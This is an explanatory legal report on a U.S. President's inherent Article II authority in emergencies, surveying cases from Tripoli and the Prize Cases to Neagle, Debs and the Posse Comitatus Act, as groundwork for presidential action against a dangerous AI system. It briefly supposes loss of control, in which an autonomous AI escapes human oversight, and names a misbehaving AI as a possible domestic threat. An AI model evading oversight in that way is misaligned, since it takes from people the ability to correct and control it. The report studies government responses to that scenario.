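# The President's Inherent Power to Act Against Immediate Threats, and How It Would Apply to AI

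## What does it mean for a President to act on inherent authority?

Inherent authority is power that a President claims directly from Article II of the U.S. Constitution, without an act of Congress. Presidents have mostly claimed it in a crisis, when they judged that Congress would move too slowly or had passed no law that covered the danger. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports in 1861 before Congress met, and Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them producing during the Korean War. The Supreme Court has accepted some of these claims and rejected others, and it has never said exactly how far the power extends.

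No court has yet ruled on a President's inherent authority over an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so any account of what a President could do about a dangerous one has to draw on older disputes. In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

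### What Congress holds and what the President holds

Most of the powers a government would want in an emergency belong to Congress. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and write the rules that govern them. Congress also provides for calling out the militia (the part-time forces of the states) to enforce federal law, put down insurrections and repel invasions. It regulates commerce with foreign nations and among the states, which covers nearly everything an AI company buys or sells. No money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. Article I also contains the Constitution's clearest emergency provision, which allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention, during a rebellion or invasion. Finally, Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out its own powers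 and those of the rest of the government, including the President's.

Article II is much shorter than Article I. It opens with the Vesting Clause: "The executive Power shall be vested in a President of the United States". The Commander in Chief Clause makes him commander of the army and navy, and of the state militias when they are in federal service. The Take Care Clause requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He may also grant pardons, receive ambassadors and, with the Senate's consent, make treaties and appoint senior officers. Article II contains almost nothing about emergencies, except that the President may call Congress into session on "extraordinary Occasions".

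In *The framers and executive prerogative*, Adler (2012) argues that the drafters left emergency power out of the Constitution on purpose. Adler, a firm critic of broad presidential claims, relies on Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that the framers suspected "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Whatever the drafters' motive, the omission leaves a gap that gives rise to claims of inherent authority. The President commands forces that Congress has raised and carries out laws that Congress has written, but he is always on duty and Congress is not.

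### Four claims that people confuse

A President's lawyers can defend his actions in a crisis on several different legal grounds, which people tend to confuse in public debates about "emergency powers."

A President is legally safest when acting on statutory authority, which is power that an act of Congress gives the President. If a statute lets the Commerce Department forbid the export of some technology, an order forbidding the export doesn't depend on any theory of the President's powers under Article II, and the only argument is about what the statute covers.

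The President also has powers implied by those listed in Article II. Fisher (2007), in *Invoking Inherent Powers*, describes these as powers that a reader can reasonably draw from express ones. For instance, nothing in the text expressly lets the President decide which regiment guards which bridge, but it would be odd to make him commander in chief without that power. A more contested example is the power to recognise foreign governments, which the Supreme Court has drawn largely from the clause about receiving ambassadors.

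A bolder claim is that the President has residual power, meaning that the words "executive Power" in the Vesting Clause grant authority beyond the powers the Constitution goes on to list. A government lawyer made this claim in its starkest form during the steel dispute, telling a federal judge that there was "enough residual power in the executive" to meet such an emergency. Fisher recounts that the lawyer added that only elections and impeachment limited this power.

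Implied and residual powers both count as inherent authority as defined at the start, since neither needs an act of Congress. But Fisher uses "inherent" only for powers beyond anything express or implied, and he finds the word so vague that it invites abuse. He has a point about the vagueness, since much of the trouble comes from shifting between a modest claim (the commander may command) and a very large one (the executive may do what the emergency requires) while using the same word.

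A President may also act while admitting that the action may lie outside the law. This draws on the old idea of prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good without law or against it. Strictly speaking, it is not a claim of legal power. Adler believes the framers had a remedy in mind for such cases. The official breaks the law, then goes to the legislature, explains why he had to, and asks it to approve the act afterward, which is called ratification. If the legislature finds the excuse poor, it can censure or impeach him instead.

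Lincoln is the best-known example of a President admitting that his authority was doubtful. At the start of the Civil War he suspended habeas corpus and spent Treasury money without an appropriation. He then told Congress that he had acted on public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify what he had done. Congress passed a law that validated his military orders as if it had authorised them beforehand. Fisher argues that Lincoln claimed a right to act against the law in an emergency but never claimed to act outside the Constitution, because Lincoln believed he had done nothing that Congress could not have authorised.

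The government can justify a single act under several of these categories. Truman's order seizing the mills cited the Constitution, the laws and his role as commander in chief. His lawyers relied on inherent power alone in the trial court, and when that went badly, they told the Supreme Court that he was merely carrying out defence programmes that Congress had approved. A reader trying to understand a presidential order should therefore ask which of the authorities listed at its start would support the order if the others failed.

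Whether Congress can overrule the President depends first on whether the power is exclusive, meaning that no statute can restrict it. Just Security's *Trump's Dictatorial Theory of Presidential Power*, an attack on the executive orders of January 2025, accepts the veto, the pardon, the removal of senior officers and the recognition of foreign governments as examples of exclusive powers, but treats them as exceptions. In other areas, Congress and the President usually share power, and the argument depends mostly on Justice Jackson's three categories, which rank presidential power by whether Congress has approved, stayed silent or objected.

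Their example of the confusion is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service. Congress had required its owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States by 19 January 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump then ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, citing his "unique constitutional responsibility" for national security. Even if he has such a responsibility, it does not follow that he may suspend a statute on the subject, and the order did not explain why he could. An order about AI would have the same gap if it invoked national security in general terms and ignored a conflicting statute.

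### What declaring a national emergency does

A declared national emergency sounds like the purest case of inherent authority. In law it is statutory authority from start to finish.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when four emergency declarations were still in force, the earliest from 1933. Under the Act, the President can declare an emergency, which lets him use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. He must name the provisions he intends to use, send the declaration to Congress, and publish it. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it.

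The border emergency of February 2019 shows how this works. President Trump wanted money for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. In declaring the emergency, he cited a statute that permits military construction during an emergency requiring the use of the armed forces. The dispute that followed was largely about whether that statute and other spending laws covered a border wall. Without such a statute, the declaration would not have allowed him to fund the wall.

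Still, the Act restrains the President only loosely. It does not define an emergency, and Congress has put many standby emergency powers in other laws. Congress also has difficulty ending a declaration against the President's wishes. The original Act let the two houses do so without his signature, but the Supreme Court struck down that type of arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Both houses passed one against the border emergency in 2019, but Trump vetoed it, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override.

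A President may have very broad emergency powers without having any inherent ones. Inherent authority matters when no statute authorizes what he wants to do, or when a statute forbids it.

### Does "executive Power" mean more than carrying out laws?

Lawyers have argued about Article II's Vesting Clause since the 1790s. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", while the Vesting Clause gives the President "the executive Power" without that qualifier. Alexander Hamilton pointed to this difference in 1793 and concluded that the powers listed later in Article II are examples of the executive power rather than a complete list.

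*The Executive Power over Foreign Affairs* (Prakash and Ramsey, 2001) gives the fullest modern version of the Vesting Clause argument. Prakash and Ramsey argue that eighteenth-century writers understood "executive power" to include foreign affairs, so the Vesting Clause gave the President every foreign affairs power that the Constitution did not give to someone else. This would explain how the President can run foreign policy, as everyone assumes he does, when the powers the Constitution lists for him seem too few for the job. Most scholars had concluded that the text left gaps that practice had to fill. Prakash and Ramsey test their theory on George Washington's administration and find that he exercised broad powers in foreign affairs without specific textual authority and without serious objection from others.

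Their theory covers only foreign affairs. Even there, the President gets no power that the Constitution assigns to another branch, and he cannot make law or appropriate money to support his diplomacy. The Heritage Foundation's essay *The Executive Vesting Clause* also reads the clause broadly. It adds the direction and removal of officers to the executive power, but notes that Article I gives some executive powers to Congress, including the power to declare war. Neither reading gives the President a general power to deal with emergencies. The foreign affairs theory would give little support to a President who wanted to shut down a computing centre in Virginia, unless he could first present the danger as a foreign one.

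Mortenson (2019), in *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative*, argues that the whole approach misreads the term "executive power." He surveyed a very large body of eighteenth-century writing and reports that the term had one ordinary meaning, the power to execute law. According to him, this power is "an empty vessel" until somebody else has made laws or given instructions. It is a strong power once laws exist, because they would have no effect without it, but it cannot supply a law that Congress never passed.

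Adler reaches the same conclusion from the records of the Constitutional Convention. James Wilson, who wanted a strong executive, described the strictly executive powers as executing the laws and appointing officers. Roger Sherman saw the office as little more than a means of carrying out the legislature's will. According to Adler, no delegate offered a wider definition. This evidence is useful but weaker than he makes it, because he also reports that the delegates spent nearly all their time on whether to have one executive or several, so they may not have settled what the executive could do.

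Defenders of the residual reading reasonably reply, in *Foreign Affairs and the Jeffersonian Executive*, that their opponents have not explained what part of the text allocates the unlisted foreign affairs powers if the Vesting Clause does not. *The Executive Power Clause* (Mortenson 2020) tries to provide that explanation, again based on the execution of existing laws. Justice Clarence Thomas adopted the residual reading for foreign affairs in a 2015 Supreme Court case about passports, but no other Justice joined his opinion. *Presidential Residual Power in Foreign Affairs* points out that he cited the 2001 article twelve times without ever defining residual power.

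Mortenson seems to have the stronger argument about what the words ordinarily meant, though historians still disagree. The dispute matters less for emergencies than its intensity suggests. If Mortenson is right, the President still commands the armed forces and keeps every power that Congress has given him by statute. He loses only a reserve of power for dangers that are neither military nor covered by legislation, and a misbehaving AI system inside the country could well be that kind of danger.

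### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

The Supreme Court's newest ruling on the Vesting Clause, *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), is easy to read too broadly. Congress had provided that the President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these grounds. The Court held 6–3 that he could fire her, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected her office.

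Chief Justice Roberts started from the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to one person, the President. He reasoned that the President cannot carry out the laws alone and so needs officers, and that because they use his power, they must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which in 1789 had treated removal as a power the President already held. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that this argument assumes its conclusion, because the question was whether "executive Power" includes an unlimited right to fire people. She added that even the English Crown had no removal power that Parliament could not restrict. In *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the “Dictatorial Presidency”* (Goldsmith 2026), Nelson, a prominent originalist (someone who reads the Constitution by its meaning when adopted), told Goldsmith he was fairly sure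 that some of the Chief Justice's claims about the First Congress were untrue.

A government lawyer defending emergency action could quote the opinion. The Supreme Court found a removal power in the words "executive Power", though Article II never mentions one, and put it beyond the reach of Congress. It also repeated Hamilton's praise for an executive who can act with secrecy and dispatch. But the FTC acted entirely under statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies the majority's working test, that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The majority even quoted Chief Justice Taft's 1926 statement that the Vesting Clause was "essentially a grant of the power to execute the laws", which is much closer to Mortenson's view than to any theory of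 residual power. Deciding who controls the officials carrying out a statute doesn't settle whether the President may act without one. The Court said that it had no occasion to define the bounds of executive power and that the President is "not all powerful", citing the steel seizure case among others.

In a crisis, the decision probably matters more for its effect on statutory authority. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that Congress had given the independent agencies broad power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought the President could not control them. The decision allows him to control them. If Congress wants those powers back, it will have to pass a law, which Gorsuch expects a President would veto, according to the Congressional Research Service.

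## When may the President answer a sudden attack without Congress?

Scholars disagree about how much authority the words "executive Power" grant, but almost all accept that if an enemy attacks the United States, the President may respond with force before Congress acts. Lawyers call this the power to repel sudden attacks. Even the scholars who most want Congress to control the use of force make an exception for it, as Sidak notes in *The Quasi War Cases* (2005), which otherwise disputes their reading of the early cases. Scholars still disagree about how far the response may go and whether it may harm people who took no part in the attack.

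### The word "declare"

The Constitution doesn't mention a power to repel sudden attacks. The phrase comes from a short debate at the Constitutional Convention on 17 August 1787, known mainly from the notes of James Madison, a Virginia delegate, in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. The draft Constitution gave the legislature the power "to make war". Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought the whole legislature would be too slow, since it would meet only once a year, and he wanted the Senate to have the power instead. Pierce Butler, also of South Carolina, preferred the President, who he believed would make war only when the nation supported it.

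Madison and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts then moved to replace "make" with "declare", "leaving to the Executive the power to repel sudden attacks". Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted to keep "make" because he feared that "declare" would narrow the legislature's power too much, but he agreed that the executive should be able to "repel and not to commence war". Gerry said he had never expected to hear a motion like Butler's in a republic. George Mason of Virginia, who was for "clogging rather than facilitating war", also preferred "declare".

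The motion passed by seven states to two. Connecticut then switched sides, after Rufus King of Massachusetts remarked that people might take "make" war to mean "conduct" it, which was the executive's job. The delegates therefore had two reasons for changing the word, one about sudden attacks and one about conducting a war already under way, and nobody can tell how many voted for each reason. Neither reason supports letting the President decide to start a war. Madison recorded no discussion of what made an attack sudden, or of whether the President could chase an attacker who had withdrawn.

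On the day they discussed "sudden attacks", the delegates couldn't agree on what the national government as a whole, let alone the President, could do about a rebellion at home. Earlier that day they had debated a clause that let the national legislature put down a rebellion in a state, but only if the state's own legislature asked for help. Some wanted to drop that condition. Gerry replied that national interference in the recent uprising in Massachusetts would have cost more lives. The delegates amended the clause and then split evenly on it, so it failed. The finished Constitution does let Congress provide for calling out the militia against insurrections.

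### Jefferson and Hamilton on Tripoli

Thomas Jefferson faced the question within months of taking office in 1801. Tripoli, a North African state that charged foreign governments for leaving their merchant ships alone, had threatened war unless the United States met new demands. Jefferson sent a small squadron to the Mediterranean to protect American ships. By the time it arrived, Tripoli had declared war and two of its cruisers had reached Gibraltar. The American schooner *Enterprise* fought a Tripolitan cruiser, killed many of its crew and captured it. The Americans then disabled the cruiser and let the survivors sail home.

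In his *Annual Message to Congress (1801)*, Jefferson explained that the ship was released because the Constitution did not authorise the navy "to go beyond the line of defense" without the approval of Congress. He invited Congress to consider authorising "measures of offense also". On this view, American sailors could fight off a ship that attacked them but could not keep it afterwards, even though its government had declared war on their country.

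Jefferson's actual orders were broader than his message to Congress suggested. Teaching American History's introduction to the message says that he misled Congress, and quotes instructions to punish Tripoli by "sinking, burning or destroying their ships & vessels wherever you shall find them". The Clements Library's *The First Barbary War* adds that he ordered the squadron's commander to blockade Tripoli. Lawyers can cite the orders to support a broad presidential power, or the message to support a narrow one. The message seems the better evidence of what the two branches accepted at the time, because Congress could hardly have agreed to a practice that the President had misdescribed to it.

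Alexander Hamilton, Jefferson's political opponent, attacked the message nine days later in *The Examination, no. 1*. He thought it absurd that the navy could kill enemy sailors but not hold them prisoner. His main argument was that one nation can create a state of war by itself. Congress's power to declare war, he wrote, applies when the country is at peace and must decide whether to go to war. If a foreign nation openly makes war on the United States, the two are "by the very fact, already at war", and Congress doesn't need to declare it. The President, he argued, may then do whatever the laws of war allow. Hamilton imagined a foreign fleet seizing Rhode Island while Congress was away. Under Jefferson's rule, the navy could defeat the enemy's ships but would then have to release them to rearm.

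Hamilton's argument was stronger on practical grounds. But under his rule, a raid by a minor power would immediately give the President all the rights of war, and Congress would have no say in how large a war to fight. People who quote Hamilton tend to leave out the limit he set. He wrote that only Congress could take the country from peace to war, even when the reason was "provocations or injuries received". The President was free to act without Congress only once the other side had openly gone to war.

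### When Congress has already set the limits

In 1804, the Supreme Court considered what happens when a President's order goes further than a statute allows, which neither man was discussing. The case arose from the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval conflict with France between 1798 and 1800. Congress had banned trade with French territory and let the President order naval commanders to stop American ships on the high seas and seize any that were sailing *to* a French port. Traders could easily evade this rule because it did not cover ships returning from one. The Secretary of the Navy therefore told his captains to look out for ships "bound to or from French ports", including American ships carrying false Danish papers.

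In December 1799 Captain Little of the frigate *Boston* seized the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing from a French port in the Caribbean to the island of St Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish. A trial judge returned the ship but refused to award damages, because Little had good reason to be suspicious. An appeal court held that Little had to pay damages, and the Supreme Court agreed.

In *Little v. Barreme*, Chief Justice Marshall left open whether the President could have ordered the seizure of the *Flying Fish* on his own authority if there had been no statute, writing that it was "by no means clear" that he could not. But Congress had authorized the navy to seize ships at sea only if they were on their way to French ports, and this ruled out seizing any others. The seizure would therefore have been unlawful even if the *Flying Fish* had been American. Marshall had at first wanted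 to excuse an officer who obeyed orders in good faith and leave the owner to seek payment from the government, but his colleagues changed his mind. He concluded that the President's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass".

Many scholars treat *Little* as proof that Congress controls even small uses of force. Sidak objects that the Quasi-War cases were about the legality of capturing ships, and that the Supreme Court has rarely cited them for anything else. He is right that Captain Little was not repelling an attack. The *Flying Fish* was a trading ship, and we can't infer from the decision how a court would treat a statute that interfered with stopping an invasion. But Marshall's reasoning applies beyond ships. The President had given a wider order than Congress allowed, and the officer who carried it out had to pay damages.

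### Lincoln's blockade

The Supreme Court's main decision on sudden attacks came from the Civil War. Confederate troops fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, on 12 April 1861. A week later Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of the ports of the seven states that had already seceded, and on 27 April he extended it to Virginia and North Carolina. Congress was not in session, and Lincoln had called it to meet on 4 July.

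A blockade uses warships to stop sea traffic with an enemy's ports, including neutral ships. *The Civil War in U.S. Foreign Relations Law* (Lee 2008) explains that international law at the time allowed blockades only during a state of war. This was awkward for Lincoln, who insisted that the Confederacy was a rebellion and not a country. He could have closed the ports under domestic law instead, but he didn't have the troops to enforce a closure on land, and foreign ships that slipped through would have faced no penalty under international law. He therefore claimed the rights of a nation at war while still denying that the Confederacy was a nation. Vladeck's *The Prize Cases and the "Dual Theory" of the Civil War* uses a historian's name for this position, the "dual theory".

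Between 17 May and 10 July the navy captured four merchant ships whose cases reached the Supreme Court. Virginians who swore loyalty to the Union owned the *Crenshaw* and the *Amy Warwick*. A British subject owned the *Hiawatha*, and a Mexican citizen owned the *Brilliante*. Federal trial courts ruled that all four were lawful prizes of war, so the owners lost their ships and cargoes.

The Virginians replied that the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property against the federal government, still covered loyal citizens. The owners of the ships leaving Richmond also complained that they had received too little warning. Neither group disputed that the blockade was valid. James Carlisle, the lawyer for the Mexican owners, did dispute it, arguing that no state of war had existed, that the President had no power to proclaim a blockade, and that a treaty kept American ports open to Mexican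 ships.

In *The Prize Cases*, the Court ruled for the government in March 1863 by five votes to four, with three Lincoln appointees in the majority. Justice Robert Grier conceded that the President "has no power to initiate or declare a war", whether against a foreign nation or an American state. But he reasoned that a war can exist without a declaration, as civil wars always do. They begin as insurrections and become wars once the rebels hold territory, raise armies and fight. If somebody else starts a war, the President is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force", without waiting for Congress to pass a special law.

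Grier wrote that the Civil War had begun suddenly as a full-scale war, and that Lincoln had to meet it "in the shape it presented itself". Grier therefore extended his argument from self-defence to a blockade. Because there was a war in fact, the President could use the methods that the laws of war allow, and neutral countries had to respect them. Britain had recognised the hostilities in its proclamation of neutrality in May 1861, so British owners could not deny that there was a war.

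Grier also held that it was for the President to decide whether the rebellion had grown into a war, and he treated the blockade proclamation as conclusive evidence that it had. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Court had similarly deferred to the President's decision to call out the militia. Grier found that the rebel territory had "a boundary marked by lines of bayonets", and that the property of people living behind it, including the Virginians, could count as enemy property however loyal they were. Lee criticises him for accepting this theory without considering its effect on the constitutional rights of loyal citizens in the South.

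Justice Samuel Nelson, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that there had been fighting, perhaps on a very large scale, but distinguished this from war in the legal sense. A legal state of war changes the position of everyone, including citizens who have done nothing and foreign traders who want no part in it. He argued that only Congress could make that change, and that it had done so on 13 July 1861, when it authorised the President to ban trade with the states in insurrection. The navy had captured all four ships before then, so he concluded that the owners should get them back.

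Nelson also answered the objection that the country would be helpless while Congress was away. Congress had foreseen the problem and passed laws that let the President immediately use the militia and the armed forces against invaders and rebels. Under those laws, the President could fight anyone who took up arms until Congress met and decided whether to go further. But he could not turn a loyal citizen into an enemy or confiscate that citizen's goods.

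All nine Justices therefore agreed that Lincoln could fight the rebels immediately, but they split over whether he could impose the burdens of war without Congress on people who had not attacked anyone.

### What the *Prize Cases* rest on

Defenders of inherent authority regularly cite the *Prize Cases*, but Grier's opinion, which Vladeck calls "not exactly a model of analytical clarity", leaves the source of the President's authority unclear. Grier relied on both the President's constitutional duty to resist an attack and acts of 1795 and 1807 that let the President use the militia and the regular forces against invasion and insurrection. Scholars still argue about whether these were separate grounds or parts of a single argument.

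The decision bears on inherent authority only if the statutes were not enough to authorize the blockade, and Lee gives a good reason to think they were not. The acts of 1795 and 1807 dealt with force against invaders and rebels, so they would have covered a blockade that stopped only American ships, Confederate ships and the ships of Confederate allies. Lincoln's blockade also stopped neutral ships, whose owners had neither invaded the country nor helped the rebellion. Lee thinks a purely defensive power under the Commander in Chief Clause could not justify stopping those ships either. He concludes that the majority found the missing authority in international law, which gave any nation at war the right to blockade its enemy.

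Congress also ratified Lincoln's military orders, in an act of 6 August 1861 that raised soldiers' pay. Members had argued most fiercely about his suspension of habeas corpus. The act declared his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers "approved and in all respects legalized". Lee points out that a lawyer defending a President today would build the whole case on a provision like that, but Grier made little of it and indicated that the result did not depend on it. One possible reason is that the Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were lawful when they did them. Grier accepted that this objection might carry weight in a criminal trial, but not in a court deciding who owned a captured ship.

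The decision in the Prize Cases seems to rest partly on inherent power, though less than that power's defenders suggest. Justice Grier's majority opinion held that an attack can put the country at war without Congress, and that the President may then fight with the usual methods of war. This is close to what Hamilton had argued in 1801. Grier did not hold that the President may do whatever an emergency requires, and he did not rely on Lincoln's own plea of necessity. He also did not have to decide whether Lincoln could have kept up the blockade against the wishes of Congress, because Congress had backed Lincoln twice by 1863.

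### Protecting Americans abroad

Three years earlier, Nelson had taken a much broader view of a President's power in a case about an attack on a foreign town. In 1854 the American warship *Cyane* bombarded and burned Greytown, on Nicaragua's Caribbean coast. Its commander, George Hollins, had orders from President Franklin Pierce and the Navy Secretary to use force in response to local seizures of American property, according to Lawfare. The Federal Judicial Center reports that many people thought the attack encroached on Congress's power to declare war, and that Pierce defended it by calling the town "a piratical resort of outlaws". The fire also destroyed the property of Calvin Durand, a New York merchant, who sued Hollins and argued that neither the President nor the secretary had authority to give such an order.

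In *Durand v. Hollins* (1860), Nelson ruled for the commander, holding that lawful orders from the President were a complete defence and that protecting the lives and property of citizens abroad was a matter for the President's discretion. In *Little*, by contrast, the captain's orders did not protect him. The difference seems to be that Congress had limited the seizures in *Little*, whereas no statute restricted Pierce's actions at Greytown.

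Executive-branch lawyers have cited *Durand* in defending modern military strikes, but it offers them weak support. Nelson was sitting in the federal circuit court in New York, so his ruling does not bind the Supreme Court. The facts are also very different from a sudden attack. The property had already been seized, so burning the town could not prevent the seizure and looks more like punishment than defence. By Hamilton's own test, the President should have asked Congress, because injuries of this kind were a reason for it to consider war.

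### Attack, force and an absent Congress

Tripoli and the blockade are the strongest precedents because they most closely match what Madison and Gerry described. In each, the President used armed force to answer a real attack when Congress was not there to decide. The other two cases lack some of these elements. Captain Little was enforcing a trade ban, and Congress had already decided which ships he could take. At Greytown, Americans had suffered injuries, but Pierce had time to ask Congress.

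The President partly controls how long Congress is absent. In 1861 Lincoln chose the date for its return, eleven weeks after he proclaimed the blockade. Nelson thought the President's emergency role ended when Congress assembled, but Grier set no such limit, and the Court has never settled how long the President may act without Congress. The argument that Congress is too slow was stronger when Pinckney expected the legislature to meet once a year. Congress can now gather within days, so a President has less time in which he can claim that he could not wait.

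The attackers in these cases were also governments or organised groups of people, and the President responded with warships and troops. In responding, he never ordered an American business to stop work or took over its premises in the United States.

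## May the President protect people and government functions at home without a statute?

The President may do this up to a point. In 1890 the Supreme Court held that the executive could give a threatened judge a bodyguard even though no act of Congress provided for one. Lawyers now use the term "protective power" for the claimed power to protect federal officers, property and functions without a statute. Unlike the power to repel sudden attacks, it doesn't require an enemy or a war, so a President can invoke it inside the country in peacetime. The Court has never decided whether he may use soldiers for this without Congress's approval, though it came close to the question in December 2025.

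### The marshal who shot David Terry

The 1890 case began with a divorce. Sarah Althea Hill said she was married to William Sharon, one of the richest men in the country, and a California court agreed. Sharon sued in federal court for a ruling that they had never married, but died before the court ruled. Hill then married her lawyer, David Terry, a former chief justice of California who carried a bowie knife and had killed a U.S. senator in a duel.

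According to *In Praise of Neagle* (Casto 2025), she shouted that somebody had paid Justice Stephen Field for the federal court's decision against her as he read it out. Field sat on the Supreme Court but also heard cases in California. Terry knocked a marshal to the floor and drew his knife in the hall outside. Both Terrys went to jail for contempt of court, and they made many threats against Field afterwards.

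Field was due back in California the next year. The Attorney General told the U.S. marshal there to hire a special deputy to protect him, and the marshal chose David Neagle, a well-known gunfighter. Terry came across Field in a restaurant during a train stop and punched him twice in the head. Neagle, who knew about the knife, shot Terry dead. The local sheriff arrested Neagle for murder.

A federal court could free Neagle only if California was holding him for something he had done "in pursuance of a law of the United States". No statute directed marshals to guard judges. If "law" meant only an act of Congress, Neagle would have to stand trial before a California jury.

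In the Supreme Court's *In re Neagle*, Justice Samuel Miller read the word "law" more widely, to include any obligation "fairly and properly inferable" from the Constitution. He asked whether the President's duty under the Take Care Clause stopped at the express terms of statutes and treaties or also covered "all the protection implied by the nature of the government under the Constitution", and concluded that it went beyond the statutes. He added that if robbers were murdering mail carriers, nobody could doubt that the President could order marshals or soldiers to protect the carriers. The case concerned a deputy marshal, so Miller didn't need to address the use of soldiers, but government lawyers still quote the passage.

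Two Justices dissented because they thought appointing a bodyguard required an act of Congress. Field took no part. Near the end of his opinion, Miller pointed to a statute that gave marshals the same powers as state sheriffs. The legal scholar Michael Glennon has argued that the decision rests on that statute. Casto dismisses this because Miller spent more than twenty pages on the Constitution and about one on the statute. Casto is surely right about what Miller thought he was deciding, but a later court that disliked the broad constitutional ground could rely on the statute instead.

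### The Pullman strike

In 1894 a strike against the Pullman Company, which made railway sleeping cars, spread to railways across much of the country. President Grover Cleveland's administration asked a federal court for an injunction, and the court ordered the strikers not to obstruct the mail or interstate commerce. The order even banned using "persuasion" to stop people from working. According to the encyclopedia entry *Debs, In Re 158 U.S. 564 (1895)*, the railway managers called the injunction a "gatling gun on paper". Cleveland also sent troops. The court found the union's leader, Eugene Debs, in contempt for disobeying the injunction and sentenced him to prison.

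The Supreme Court unanimously refused to release Eugene Debs. Justice David Brewer wrote in *In re Debs* that "the strong arm of the national government" could brush away obstructions to interstate commerce and the mails. He added that in an emergency, the army and the militia were available to make people obey the nation's laws.

The executive in *Debs* had gone to a judge first, so the case supports less than the general emergency power this language suggests. Debs went to prison for defying a court order that he could have challenged in that court. Brewer also pointed to existing legislation, describing the national powers over commerce and the mail as "not dormant" because Congress had already used them. As the encyclopedia entry says, no statute authorised this particular injunction, and Brewer relied on broad ideas of national supremacy. But the government was removing obstructions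 to a postal service that Congress had created and railways that Congress had chosen to regulate. Congress could also change the remedy, and in 1932 the Norris–LaGuardia Act took away most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in labour disputes.

### How far *Neagle* reaches

Henry Monaghan took an influential middle position in *The Protective Power of the Presidency* (1993). He accepted that the President may protect federal personnel, property and instrumentalities (the bodies and equipment the government works through) without a statute, but denied that the President has any general power to make rules for private people, which requires legislation. On this reading, the President could post guards around a federal computing centre but could not use the same power to tell a private company how to run its own.

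Monaghan's distinction is easiest to apply when the government acts against someone who is already breaking the law. Neagle imposed no new rule on Terry, since California already prohibited assaulting a judge. The distinction is harder to apply when protection requires closing a street or ordering a crowd to move, because some of the people affected may have done nothing illegal. Guards need some power over private people, since they would be of little use if they could never give orders to the public. Under Monaghan's distinction, the government must at least show how each order protects a federal person or thing.

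Casto is more concerned with how lawyers have applied *Neagle* to action abroad. Miller had supported his argument with an incident from 1853, when the Austrian navy seized Martin Koszta in the Turkish port of Smyrna. Koszta was a Hungarian rebel who had declared under oath that he meant to become an American citizen. An American captain, Duncan Ingraham, trained his guns on the Austrian ship until the Austrians gave Koszta up to the French consul. Congress voted Ingraham a gold medal. Miller asked the dissenters which act of Congress had authorised the rescue, and they answered that the President could act in that case because it concerned foreign relations.

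Casto accepts *Neagle* as a strong precedent for rescuing Americans held abroad, provided that no statute prohibits it. But he finds it strange that a case about a bodyguard has become a "go-to precedent" for attacks on other countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, executive branch lawyers cited *Neagle* to support a broad power to strike terrorists and the nations supporting them, which Casto calls questionable. They cited it again in 2014 to support air strikes in the Middle East. No court ruling on the President's foreign affairs powers has mentioned the Koszta passage. Casto is even more critical of *Durand v. Hollins*, the Greytown case.

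### Soldiers and the Posse Comitatus Act

Neagle was a civilian. If a President wants to use soldiers, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts what they can do. A *posse comitatus* is the group of people whom a sheriff or marshal calls on for help. Federal troops had kept order in the South during Reconstruction, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Use of Military to Quell Protests, Civil Disturbances* explains that Congress passed the Act the year after Reconstruction ended to keep the military out of civilian law enforcement. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the army or the other listed services "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it.

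The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions guide the executive branch, has long held that protecting something is different from executing the laws. It applied this view in April 1971, when antiwar protesters called the Mayday Movement planned to shut down the government by stopping federal employees from getting to work. In *Authority to Use Troops to Prevent Interference With Federal Employees* (1971), William Rehnquist, who ran the office and later became Chief Justice, advised the army that the President could use troops to keep the roads open. He argued that Congress in 1878 wanted to stop marshals from calling out soldiers on their own initiative, not to limit the President's inherent authority to protect federal property and functions.

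Rehnquist's history may be sound, but the Act applies to "whoever" uses troops to execute the laws and doesn't single out minor officials. He also overstated *Debs* when he wrote that the Supreme Court had upheld Cleveland's use of troops. The Court had upheld an injunction and a prison sentence, and it mentioned the army in passing.

A year earlier, Rehnquist (1970) had applied the same reasoning to foreign embassies in the United States, which he thought troops could guard when the danger went beyond routine police work. Embassies don't belong to the federal government and their staff don't work for it, so the argument has to be that keeping foreign diplomats safe is a federal function. That seems reasonable for embassies, but "function" is a much vaguer word than "officer" or "property", which leaves the government's lawyers a lot of room for interpretation.

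### What the Insurrection Act adds

Congress has given the President a clear exception to the 1878 Act in the Insurrection Act, a group of provisions that lets him use the armed forces at home during serious disorder. These provisions descend from the early militia and army statutes that Justice Grier cited in the *Prize Cases*.

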